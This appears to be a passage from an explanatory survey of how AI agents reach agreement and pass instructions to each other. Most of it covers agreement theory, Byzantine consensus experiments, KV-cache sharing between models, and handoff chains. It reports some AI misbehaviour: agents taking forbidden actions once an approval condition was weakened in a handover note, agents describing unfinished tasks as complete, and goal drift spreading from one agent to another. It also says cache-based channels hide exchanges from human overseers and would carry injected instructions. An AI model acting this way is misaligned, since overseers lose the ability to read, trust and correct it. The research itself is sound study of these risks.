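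Exact estimates could take many bits to write down, so Aaronson also considers two-bit messages. The agents imagine an observer who sees only their messages, and each reports whether its own estimate is above, below or close to the observer's. The number of messages is still of the order of 1/(δε²). Ignoring constant factors, for a fixed δ the agents need about 1/ε² bits, which is 100 bits at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. The constant in the proof is in the thousands, but Aaronson did not try to make it small. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know, so it is the same for two agents that have each read a million pages as for two that have each read one.

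Short conversations can still require enormous calculations. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones, but the work grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is already a million at ε = 0.1. Ideal agents also behave very differently from people. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average.

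### More agents and more objectives

Nayebi (2025) gets a less encouraging result for larger groups. In his framework, *N* agents, some of whom may be people, have to agree within ε on each of *M* objectives. He derives a lower bound of order

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits.

With one objective, ε = 0.01 and base-2 logarithms, log(1/ε) is about 6.6. Up to a constant, 10 agents then need about 660 bits, 20 need about 2,660, and 1,000 need about 6.6 million. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of bits, while doubling the number of objectives only doubles it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi concludes from this that no amount of computing power can remove the overhead of alignment when there are many agents or many objectives, and that encoding "all human values" is intractable. He recommends reducing the number of objectives or setting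 priorities among them.

Aaronson's 1/ε² is an upper bound on the number of bits two agents need to exchange, while Nayebi's figure is a lower bound on the number agents need in the hardest cases. Their dependence on ε is consistent, since log(1/ε) is much smaller than 1/ε², and Aaronson also proves a lower bound of order log(1/ε) for two agents.

They do seem to conflict over *N*. Aaronson's extension of his method to a network of *N* agents needs on the order of *N*d²/(δε²) messages, where *d* is the greatest number of steps between any two agents. If every agent can write to a central one, *d* stays at 2 as the group grows, so doubling *N* only doubles the number of messages.

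The difference comes largely from Nayebi's proof, which counts what each pair of agents needs separately and adds up the results. In Aaronson's network, an agent passes on what it has learned, so one message can serve many pairs. Suppose 20 agents each hold a number and all need the average. If every pair swaps numbers, they send 380 messages. If 19 of them write to a lead agent and it sends the average back to each, they send 38. The quadratic growth is therefore best read as the result of settling everything in pairs. Aaronson's linear bound is for making agreement likely within each pair considered separately. Making it likely that all pairs agree at once would require a much smaller δ, and his upper bound would then grow with the cube of *N*.

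Both proofs assume a common prior, which hides the problem of interpretation. As Aaronson points out, agents with a common prior start out agreeing on how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is. They could still have different evidence about what the shop's owner meant by "faster", but they could not start with different understandings of the word itself. Nayebi's upper bound allows for different priors, but it then includes a term that grows with the number of possible situations in each task. That number can be huge, so reconciling different priors may take far more communication than exchanging evidence.

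Aaronson mentions a defence of common priors for people: if two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, and their priors were the same before it took effect. The argument is shaky for people because it leads back to their genes. It fits copies of one model better, because they start from identical weights. But they would also have to treat everything in their contexts as evidence and weigh it as Bayes' rule requires, and nothing in their construction ensures this.

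### Consensus with faulty agents

Many group decisions, such as which version of a program to release, need a single answer and cannot be made by averaging opinions. Computer scientists say that agents have reached consensus when all the properly working ones have settled on the same value or decision. The other agents may be Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way at all. A Byzantine agent may be an enemy, a broken program, or an agent whose goal has drifted.

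If *N* agents can all message each other directly and reliably, and *B* of them are Byzantine, a method that guarantees consensus exists exactly when

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

A group of three cannot reliably agree if even one member is Byzantine. Suppose the first agent tells the second to attack, and the third reports that the first told it to retreat. The second agent knows that one of them is lying but cannot tell which. With a fourth agent, the honest ones can compare enough reports to agree on what to do. By the same formula, a group of 1,000 agents can tolerate 333 Byzantine members. Exact agreement takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages. If some agents cannot reach each other directly, the network must also have enough separate routes between them.

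The formula shows only that a working method exists. Language models in conversation don't follow such a method unless somebody gives them one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well they reach agreement without one, using a game. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it proposed a number, gave its reasons, read the other agents' proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

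Without any Byzantine agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of the runs. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most of the failures were timeouts, in which the agents kept talking until the rounds ran out. The models were small ones from the Qwen3 family. The version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the version with 8 billion.

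Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4% of runs to 59.1%, even though all the agents were honest. Runs without the warning took half as long. Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, and even one was enough to wreck consensus. The Byzantine agents mostly kept the others from settling on any number, and rarely tricked them into settling on a bad one.

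In the game without Byzantine agents, the agents would have finished after one exchange if they had all followed a simple rule and adopted the lowest starting number. They had a common aim, reliable messages and plenty of time, but no common rule for choosing among equally good options, and many groups never established one by talking.

### Filtering out extreme proposals

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) adds a classical safeguard to a similar game. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, a simple program removes the *B* highest and the *B* lowest. Suppose there are two Byzantine agents (*B* = 2) and the proposals are 2, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 49. The agent sees only 22, 23 and 25, so the extreme values cannot pull it in either direction.

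Their groups had 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model from Meta, and a varying number of Byzantine agents that pushed towards one end of the range or the other. With two or four Byzantine agents, well within the limit of *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, the unfiltered groups agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. With the filter, they agreed in 90% to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is too large and regular to be chance.

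With six Byzantine agents, the unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds of conversation, while the filtered groups had converged by the tenth round. The person who sets up the filter does not need to know the exact number of Byzantine agents. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove six values from each end, the groups agreed every time with zero, two or four Byzantine agents. With zero, the filter raised the agreement rate from 60% to 100%, which suggests that the honest agents had been distracting one another.

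The filter faced easy opponents. The Byzantine agents did not know about it and proposed the extreme values it removes, which is also why it kept working beyond the theoretical limit. A cleverer opponent could try to get past it by proposing values within the honest agents' range. In a network where not every agent could message every other, the filter added little because groups without it already did well.

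The larger difficulty is that plans and interpretations, unlike numbers, have no highest or lowest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the classical approach to language models by using confidence. An earlier scheme asked each agent how confident it was in its own answer, but a Byzantine agent can claim to be certain. In the newer method, the receiving agent works out how much confidence the answer deserves.

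### Coordination among stronger models

Neither of the two consensus studies used a model close to the best of 2026, and the gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger models would do better at the consensus game. Experiments at Anthropic with its larger models partly support this. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. In the groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

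Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the finished games were bad. The newer models had therefore learned to avoid code conflicts, which is useful but does not require them to agree on what they are making.

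Anthropic also tested how well its models cope with an unreliable source. An agent had to choose routes it could not see, using reports from four scripted scouts. The reports overlapped, so a scout that lied would eventually contradict the honest ones, but nobody warned the agent that any scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Stronger models can evidently filter out some false reports themselves, at least when they have honest reports for comparison.

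### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents can agree and still fail to combine what they know. Suppose a website breaks if exactly one of its two servers has a new version of the software, and each server has an independent 50% chance of having it. One agent knows that the first server has the new version, and another knows that the second does not. Each puts the chance that the site is broken at 50%. They share their estimates, see that they agree and stop talking, although their two facts together prove that the site is broken.

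All of Aumann's conditions hold here, so better reasoning about each other's estimates would not help. The agents have to exchange the facts themselves. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reward two agents can lose if they stop talking once they agree. The agents see different things and share one reward. In some cases, they immediately agree on the best action but earn only 2^(−*c*/2), where *c* is the number of bits that the best conversation would take. If *c* is 10, they earn 1/32 out of a maximum of 1.

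The agents could instead keep talking until further messages would never change their choice, but Bedaywi and colleagues prove that this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, that could mean roughly a million rounds, even though an agent could state exactly what it had observed in 20 bits.

Psychologists study the same failure in people using hidden-profile tasks, which go back to work by Stasser and Titus. For example, four people might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different one of the four points in favour of the second. Everyone therefore starts with three points for the first candidate and one for the second, although the full list favours the second by four to three.

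Human groups do badly at pooling facts that are split among their members. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two habits that get in the way. People mention facts that everyone knows more often than facts that only they know, and they prefer to share facts that support the option they already like. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were split up than when everyone had all of them.

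With language models, researchers can distinguish poor discussion from poor reasoning. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares a single agent that has all the facts with a group whose members each have only some of them. If the single agent chooses correctly and the group does not, the problem lies in the discussion.

Anthropic ran this comparison on groups of four agents that chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if a majority voted for the better option. Groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the facts all four agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every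 time. If the facts fit in one agent's context, giving them all to that agent is therefore safer than relying on a discussion.

An agent with a decisive fact has to recognise its importance, mention it and persist when the others disagree. The others then have to give that fact more weight than their own majority view. Protecting a group against a Byzantine agent requires nearly the opposite. The filter that Anand and Pappas used removes the proposals furthest from the rest, and in a hidden-profile task these may come from the one agent that has understood the problem. If only one of the shop's agents had seen the owner's note about customers' phones, such a filter could remove the correct reading of "faster".

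Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best both at resisting the lying scout and at finding the hidden answer, so an agent can improve at both. To do so, it has to judge a message by its evidence and the sender's record, not by how many other agents agree with it.

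## Passing internal states between models instead of text

An agent may fail to mention a decisive fact it has, so some researchers would rather not depend on agents putting what they know into words. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numerical states to another, which continues working from them. These states can carry far more information than text, so passing them might also keep agents closer to a common understanding of their task.

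### What a word leaves out

To continue a text, a language model turns its context into a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token and adds it to the text. Suppose one of the online shop's agents gives "pages" a probability of 55% and "servers" 45%, and the software picks "pages". Another agent that reads the word cannot tell how close the choice was unless the first agent explains it.

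A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 latent methods, Liu (2026) makes a similar comparison but points out that a message of many tokens can carry much more than one.

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue against text because it loses part of the sender's internal state. Many internal states lead to the same sentence, so a receiver cannot recover the sender's state from the words. If *h* is the sender's state and *ĥ* is the receiver's reconstruction, each message leaves an error of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖. Zhou and colleagues argue that these errors add up over many rounds, until agents that started with the same understanding act on different ones. They also blame training,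 which teaches models to predict the next token but not to keep to a role or task.

Agents don't need identical states to pursue the same goal, which weakens this argument. A programmer and a reviewer, for example, should be in different states. The errors matter only if they change what the agents do, and the formula doesn't measure that. Text also has an advantage here, because an agent can copy a sentence exactly. The shop owner's instruction can pass through a hundred agents unchanged if each quotes it instead of paraphrasing it.

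### The key-value cache

Most latent methods pass on a larger object than one hidden state. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer it computes a query, a key and a value for every token. All three are lists of numbers. The model compares a new token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more weight the layer gives to the value that belongs to it. A key is therefore a little like the label on a folder, and a value like the contents. For a query *q*, keys *K* of length *d* and values *V*, the layer computes

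softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where softmax turns the matching scores into weights that add up to 1.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) gives dimensions for the open model Qwen3-8B that work out to 73,728 numbers in the cache per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 megabytes, while the text itself takes up a few kilobytes.

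### Joining the caches of two copies

Two copies of one model can share a cache without any training. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, do it this way:

1. Agent A processes its system prompt and the user's request, then writes its output. Its cache covers all of this, say 1,000 tokens.
2. Agent B processes only its own system prompt, say 200 tokens.
3. In every layer, the software places A's keys and values after B's.
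4. Each key also encodes its token's position, as a rotation that increases along the text. A's tokens had positions 1 to 1,000, which overlap with B's, so the software rotates A's keys to positions 201 to 1,200.
5. B begins to write, and its queries can match keys from either part.

Jin and colleagues assume that a cache has about the same effect as the text it was computed from, if both agents run the same model. One difference is that the keys and values for A's output in the joined cache reflect A's instructions, whereas they would reflect B's if B had read the output as text.

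*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, which also removes most of the text that agents write. In a typical set-up, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver run in turn on the same model, and only the solver produces text. Instead of choosing tokens, each of the other three feeds its latest hidden state back in as its next input, often for dozens of steps, and then hands the growing cache to the next agent.

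### Translating between different models

Different models encode information differently in their internal states, so a transfer between them usually needs a trained translator. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) has both models process the same input. A small network then converts the sender's cache to the receiver's format and blends it into the receiver's cache, and learned gates control which layers it affects.

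Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, developed dense latent communication, which also works when the receiver has not seen the input. Their translator removes the position rotations from the sender's keys and pairs each receiver layer with the sender layer at the same relative depth. Small networks convert the keys and values, and the translator then adds the receiver's own rotations. Chen and colleagues first trained the translator for 30,000 steps to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, then for 2,000 steps to help the receiver answer questions.

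Every ordered pair of models needs its own translator, so a group of ten different models could need 90. The methods also require access to the models' internals, so researchers test them on open models, most of which are small.

Without a translator, transfer between different models often fails completely. Khare took Qwen3 models of different sizes whose caches have the same shape and replaced one model's cache with another's. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 52.7% of the science questions in the ARC-Challenge test correctly from its own cache, but 24.4% from the cache of a model with 1.7 billion, where guessing would give about 25%. The drop was much smaller when a 4-billion-parameter model used the cache of an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 83.5%, compared with 87.0% from its own cache, and blending the two caches in equal parts raised its score to 91.5%.

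Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, help explain these failures. They gave one copy of a small model a passage containing the answer to a question, and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered correctly 18% of the time without help, and 66.5% when it read the full passage. They then replaced the correct keys with the most similar of 6,000 real keys that the same model had produced elsewhere, and accuracy fell to zero. The softmax weights depend on which keys match best, so even a small change in the keys can direct attention to the wrong tokens.

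When the receiver kept its own cache and could also consult the other copy's, it reached 55.5% without training and 69.5% with a small trained adapter. With a sender from another model family, it never exceeded 8%, no better than when the sender's passage also lacked the answer. An agent built on a different model can still use a sentence much more easily than a raw cache.

### Accuracy and speed compared with text

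Trained translators often do better than text, but the results vary by task. Chen and colleagues tested all six ordered pairs of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When both agents could see the question, the translated cache beat text by 6 to 22.4 percentage points on the competition problems in MATH-500. Text did better on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and for five of the six pairs on medical questions. The translator was trained on mathematics and school science, which probably explains part of this pattern.

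In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the evidence for each question between two models. Their method, XKV, was 6.8 times as fast as exchanging text and scored higher on four of five sets of questions. The table below compares text with internal states for several methods, including Khare's blended caches and Draft-KV, a trained method.

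| Method | Sender and receiver | Test | Text | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense latent communication | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| Draft-KV | Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | MMLU-Redux | 72.1% | 78.0% |
| XKV | Nine pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Llama | Average score on five question sets | 48.9 | 52.4 |
| Blended caches | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 75.6% | 74.8% |
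| LatentMAS | Copies of Qwen3-8B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.0% | 46.4% |

In the first row, only the model that received text was also given the question. The cache still gave the better result, with about a fifth of the estimated computation.

The LatentMAS result comes from a rerun of the system in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS scored lower than communication in text on all seven tasks, although the original LatentMAS paper reports consistent improvements. It did save many tokens and much time on easy questions. On one science test, the agents running Qwen3-8B produced 324 tokens instead of 2,182 and took 4.6 seconds instead of 21.9, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

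The measured speedup depends on whether the timing ends when the answer starts or when it is complete. In Khare's tests, the 4-billion-parameter model began its answer after 0.12 seconds with blended caches and after 1.47 seconds with text, 12 times as long. The gap was proportionally smaller for the whole answer, which took 2.56 seconds with the caches and 3.92 with text, because the receiver still had to write it out. Jin and colleagues found that groups sharing caches used a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of groups that exchanged text.

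Some of the accuracy gains probably come from training rather than from the richer channel. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, two agents each had a document that a third agent needed. The third agent gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time with translated caches, compared with 23.8% when it received the complete documents as text. Lost information can't explain the difference, since the text was complete, but the translator's training on this kind of task could.

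### Whether the receiver uses the message

The receiver's score can rise even if it learned nothing from the sender. The translator may have adapted the receiver to the test, or the extra processing may have helped. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for an unrelated question. Accuracy should fall if the message's content matters.

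With Cache-to-Cache, the content of the messages hardly affected the receiver's accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, communication raised accuracy by 15.44 points, but only 0.42 points depended on getting the right message. On MMLU-Redux, communication added 12.29 points, and the receiver did slightly better with the wrong messages than with the right ones. With LatentMAS, the gain on ARC-Challenge was 4.86 points, of which 0.60 depended on the content. These results come from small models, and both the sender and the receiver saw the question, so the sender may have had little to add.

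*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a similar audit of LatentMAS, found that content mattered more in some cases. On 60 MATH-500 problems, messages between copies of Qwen3-4B raised accuracy by 15 points. Messages from other problems accounted for 8.33 of those points, and the right content accounted for the remaining 6.67. On school mathematics problems, communication seemed to make almost no difference because two effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message from another problem lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17 of them.

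Wu and colleagues also showed that a latent channel can carry useful content. In Draft-KV, the sender drafts an answer and passes on only the draft's keys and values. With an 8-billion-parameter sender, a half-billion-parameter receiver scored 78.0% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 37.5% alone and 36.4% with the wrong messages. It scored 72.1% when it received the same drafts as text.

Sending more of the cache does not necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues sent just one of its 36 layers, accuracy on GPQA rose from 46.4% to 49.4% with Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues found that a receiver given the mathematics problem did almost as well with only 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values as with all of them. Without the problem, it did badly even with 150. How much of the cache a receiver needs therefore depends on the information it already has.

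### Does a shared cache mean a shared goal?

All these experiments scored answers to questions or programming tasks. None measured whether a receiver keeps the objective its developer assigned. The scores can't show this, because two agents can solve the same equation without sharing a goal.

Jin and colleagues came closest by testing whether a model still follows an instruction after the transfer. They inserted an instruction to answer in Chinese into long texts and asked Qwen3-8B 351 questions about them. When the instruction was in the middle, the model followed it 73.3% of the time with a cache and 15.6% with text. When it was at the end, the model always followed it. In another test, they added ten sentences of unrelated reasoning to half-finished mathematics solutions. Accuracy was 93% with a cache and 47% with text.

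A goal stated early in a long exchange might therefore survive better in a cache than in text. The gap is surprisingly large, though, since the method assumes that a cache and its text have nearly the same effect. The instruction to use Chinese was an extra task, and Jin and colleagues counted following it as a success. But if an attacker or a drifting agent had inserted that instruction, the cache would also have made the receiver more likely to follow it.

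Caches might help with divergent interpretation. If agent A in the online shop takes "make the site faster" to be about loading times, the states it forms while reading the phrase may reflect this, even if A never writes it down. Agent B might then adopt A's reading from the cache, but it could adopt a mistaken reading just as easily.

In Jin and colleagues' method, the cache also includes A's system prompt, which B would not normally see. If a lead agent has told A to write a program and B to find faults in it, B gets A's instructions along with its own, which might make B less critical.

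The sender's cache also contains any drift in its recent work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that agents that otherwise keep to their goal often adopt the drift when they receive context from weaker agents that have drifted. Those agents received the context as text, so extending the result to caches is only an inference. The same effect seems likely between copies of one model, because the receiver can attend to everything the sender wrote, including drift that a short written message might have left out.

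Passing on a cache also does not create the mutual belief that a shared goal requires. The transfer goes one way, so A gets no information about how B has interpreted the task until B sends something back.

### Messages that people can read

Liu considers readability the decisive advantage of text, and Zhou and colleagues accept that it supports human oversight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) likewise says the drawback of latent channels is that a third party can no longer read the exchange. If the shop's agents write to each other, the owner can search their messages and discover that A and B mean different things by "faster", whereas an exchange of caches leaves the owner with only hundreds of megabytes of numbers.

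*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that internal states may contain sensitive information even though people can't read them. An agent that passes on its whole cache could pass on customers' details without anyone noticing.

Written messages are useful to an overseer even if, as a defender of latent communication can point out, nobody reads every message at machine speed and agents' words are not always reliable. Another model can check the messages while the work is going on, and people can go back to them after a failure. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Cemri and others in which agents described tasks as complete without having carried them out, but an overseer can compare a false report in plain language with the files.

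*HyLaT* (2026) uses both internal states and text. Liu describes a common compromise in which agents exchange internal states while they work and give their final answers in text. This saves time, but it would hide drift like agent C's until the final report. Agents could instead state the goal, their interpretation of it and any change of plan in text, and use caches only for large amounts of working material.

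## How one instruction comes to be read in several ways

Suppose the owner of the online shop now works through a lead agent and writes to it: "Make the site faster before Saturday's sale. Don't change the checkout page until the payments team has approved it." The lead looks through the code and writes a brief for each of five helpers. Each helper sees little beyond its brief and the files it opens. The helpers may start from several versions of the instruction, even if no agent has made an obvious mistake.

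### From the owner to the helpers

Some misreadings come from ambiguous wording. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that tells another to "set the counter". The receiver may set a different counter than the sender meant, or set the right one to a different value. In a longer invented example, an agent that manages a city's power grid after a blackout reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that the substation is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Each agent used the word as people in its line of work do, so neither had a reason to question it.

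Other misreadings concern limits that nobody states, such as the budget when someone tells an agent to "buy me new shoes". Anthropic warns that agents may follow such an instruction literally, at the expense of the person's other aims. The shop's owner didn't mention picture quality, because no shop wants blurred photographs. The lead may have learned this from a style guide, but the helper that compresses the pictures has only its brief. Stating a limit doesn't always help. In a system prompt, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reid and colleagues note that Grok seems to have treated this permission as an order to be politically incorrect.

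Agents often invent details missing from a request instead of asking for them. They tended to do this in *Noisy-ToolBench*, a test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026) that gave them requests with missing or ambiguous information. The way tools work probably encourages this. For example, an agent can't run a command to set a counter without supplying a number. The next agent then finds the number in a file and can't tell that it was a guess.

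The lead has to summarise the instruction, which creates a different risk for the ban on changing the checkout page. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such conditions in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each task, a reviewer had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and another agent chose an action based on the note, without access to the original policy.

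When the note carried the condition over directly, the condition always survived and the agent never took a forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, the condition lost its force in 97.2% of the notes, and the agent took a forbidden action in 31.9% of the tasks. Notes that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the condition less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%.

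The condition often stayed in the text even when its meaning was weakened. One note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, so a search for the word "approval" would not have revealed the problem. In a separate comparison, light summaries weakened a quarter of the conditions without causing any forbidden action, so someone who checked only the results would have missed the weakening.

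To test whether the damaged notes caused the forbidden actions, Sun and colleagues restored the full condition in 64 of them. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The agent's instructions had made these actions more likely, because they told it to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. When the instructions told it to check for authorisation instead, it took forbidden actions only 1.6% of the time, even with the damaged notes.

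### Ten handoffs in a row

A simple calculation shows how small losses add up. Suppose each handoff keeps the checkout condition with probability *p* = 0.95, independently of the others, and no agent recovers the condition once it is lost. The chance that it survives *n* handoffs is *p*ⁿ. For ten handoffs, this is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each handoff between agents has an independent 95% chance of keeping a condition in an instruction, about 40% of ten-handoff chains lose that condition. If the instruction contains five such conditions, all five survive ten handoffs only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). For a single condition to survive ten handoffs 95% of the time, each handoff would have to keep it about 99.5% of the time.

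In several common situations, the errors are not independent. Suppose the lead writes to ten helpers directly. If it writes ten separate briefs and the errors are independent, all ten helpers receive the condition 60% of the time. If it sends everyone the same brief, all ten receive the condition 95% of the time, and none receive it the other 5%. The shared brief is the better choice here, but when it is wrong, no helper has a correct version to compare it with.

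Conditions also differ in how easily agents lose them. If half of them survive every handoff and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.9, then on average 95% survive the first handoff. After ten handoffs, about 67% remain, compared with 60% if every condition had the same 95% chance of surviving each handoff, because the fragile ones disappear early and the rest are safe. Copies of one model probably produce this pattern, since they tend to leave out the same kinds of detail.

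Finally, an agent can recover a lost condition by reading the owner's original message, however many times the instruction has been summarized. The calculation therefore applies to a chain in which each agent sees only what the previous one wrote.

### The telephone game

Researchers have built such chains by having language models play the telephone game, in which players pass a message from one to the next. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through Gemini 3.0 Flash 100 times. Each pass used a fresh agent with no memory, which had to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 details.

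On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 passes, after which the text hardly changed. If every detail had faced the same constant risk and 8.8 had survived to the end, about 21 would have remained after 20 passes, but only about nine did. The losses therefore fit the mixture of fragile and sturdy details much better than a single survival rate.

The place name survived in every chain, the city council's name in half, and the result of the council's vote in 30%. Hedged statements had a half-life of one pass, so a warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could turn into a flat statement or disappear. The article shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, so a reader would have had no obvious sign that the remaining claims had once been less certain.

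Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of certainty, the gap between the most and least certain versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60 over 100 passes. The tentative versions became more confident and the confident ones less so. If instructions behave the same way, a strict ban and a mild preference could end up sounding similar, which would fit what Sun and colleagues saw in their handover notes.

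A third text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable at the end of the chains, and only 59% of the final texts acknowledged any trade-off. Such losses matter for goals that require a balance, such as making pages load faster without spoiling the pictures. Readers found the final texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

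The wording of the task affects how much a text changes. Telling agents to share "the important parts" encourages them to drop the rest. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested older models in chains of 50 passes, asking them to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. An attractor is an end point that texts approach from different starting points. The looser tasks pulled texts towards attractors more strongly than rephrasing did, and the pull was stronger on a text's toxicity than on its length.

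*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeatedly translating a text distorted it more as the chain grew longer. Restrictive instructions and a lower temperature (which makes a model's output less random) reduced the distortion but did not remove it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cautions that telling agents in an experiment to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may itself make the message look more stable than it otherwise would.

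A helper in the shop has a harder job than the players in these games because it has to adapt what it receives to a new task. But it can discover errors by doing the work. A player in the telephone game never has to act on the message, so they never find out that a missing detail was needed.

### Classifying the failures of agent teams

The experiments so far isolate one cause at a time, whereas Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected traces, or logs of everything the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for running groups of agents on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Six experts read an initial set of about 150 traces without fixed categories and developed a classification from them. They refined the definitions until independent annotators reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect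 agreement and 0 is chance. A language model, checked against the experts, then applied the classification to more than 1,600 traces.

The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Cemri and colleagues revised their work during 2025, so two sets of figures are in circulation. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, quotes the earlier set.

| Group of failures | Earlier share | Revised share |
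|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | about 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | about 32% |
| Weak or missing checks | 21.3% | about 24% |

The 44% of failures in the first group can't all be attributed to unclear instructions. Agents repeating steps they have already finished account for 15.7% of all failures, the largest share in the group, and agents not recognising when to stop account for another 12.4%. Failure to follow the task's specification accounts for 11.8%. Some of these cases may be misreadings, but a trace doesn't always show how an agent understood its task. In the second group, failure to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8%. All these figures are shares of the observed failures, so they don't measure how often a team fails.

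Cemri and colleagues also used models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents in these runs had private files and worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with conflicting aims.

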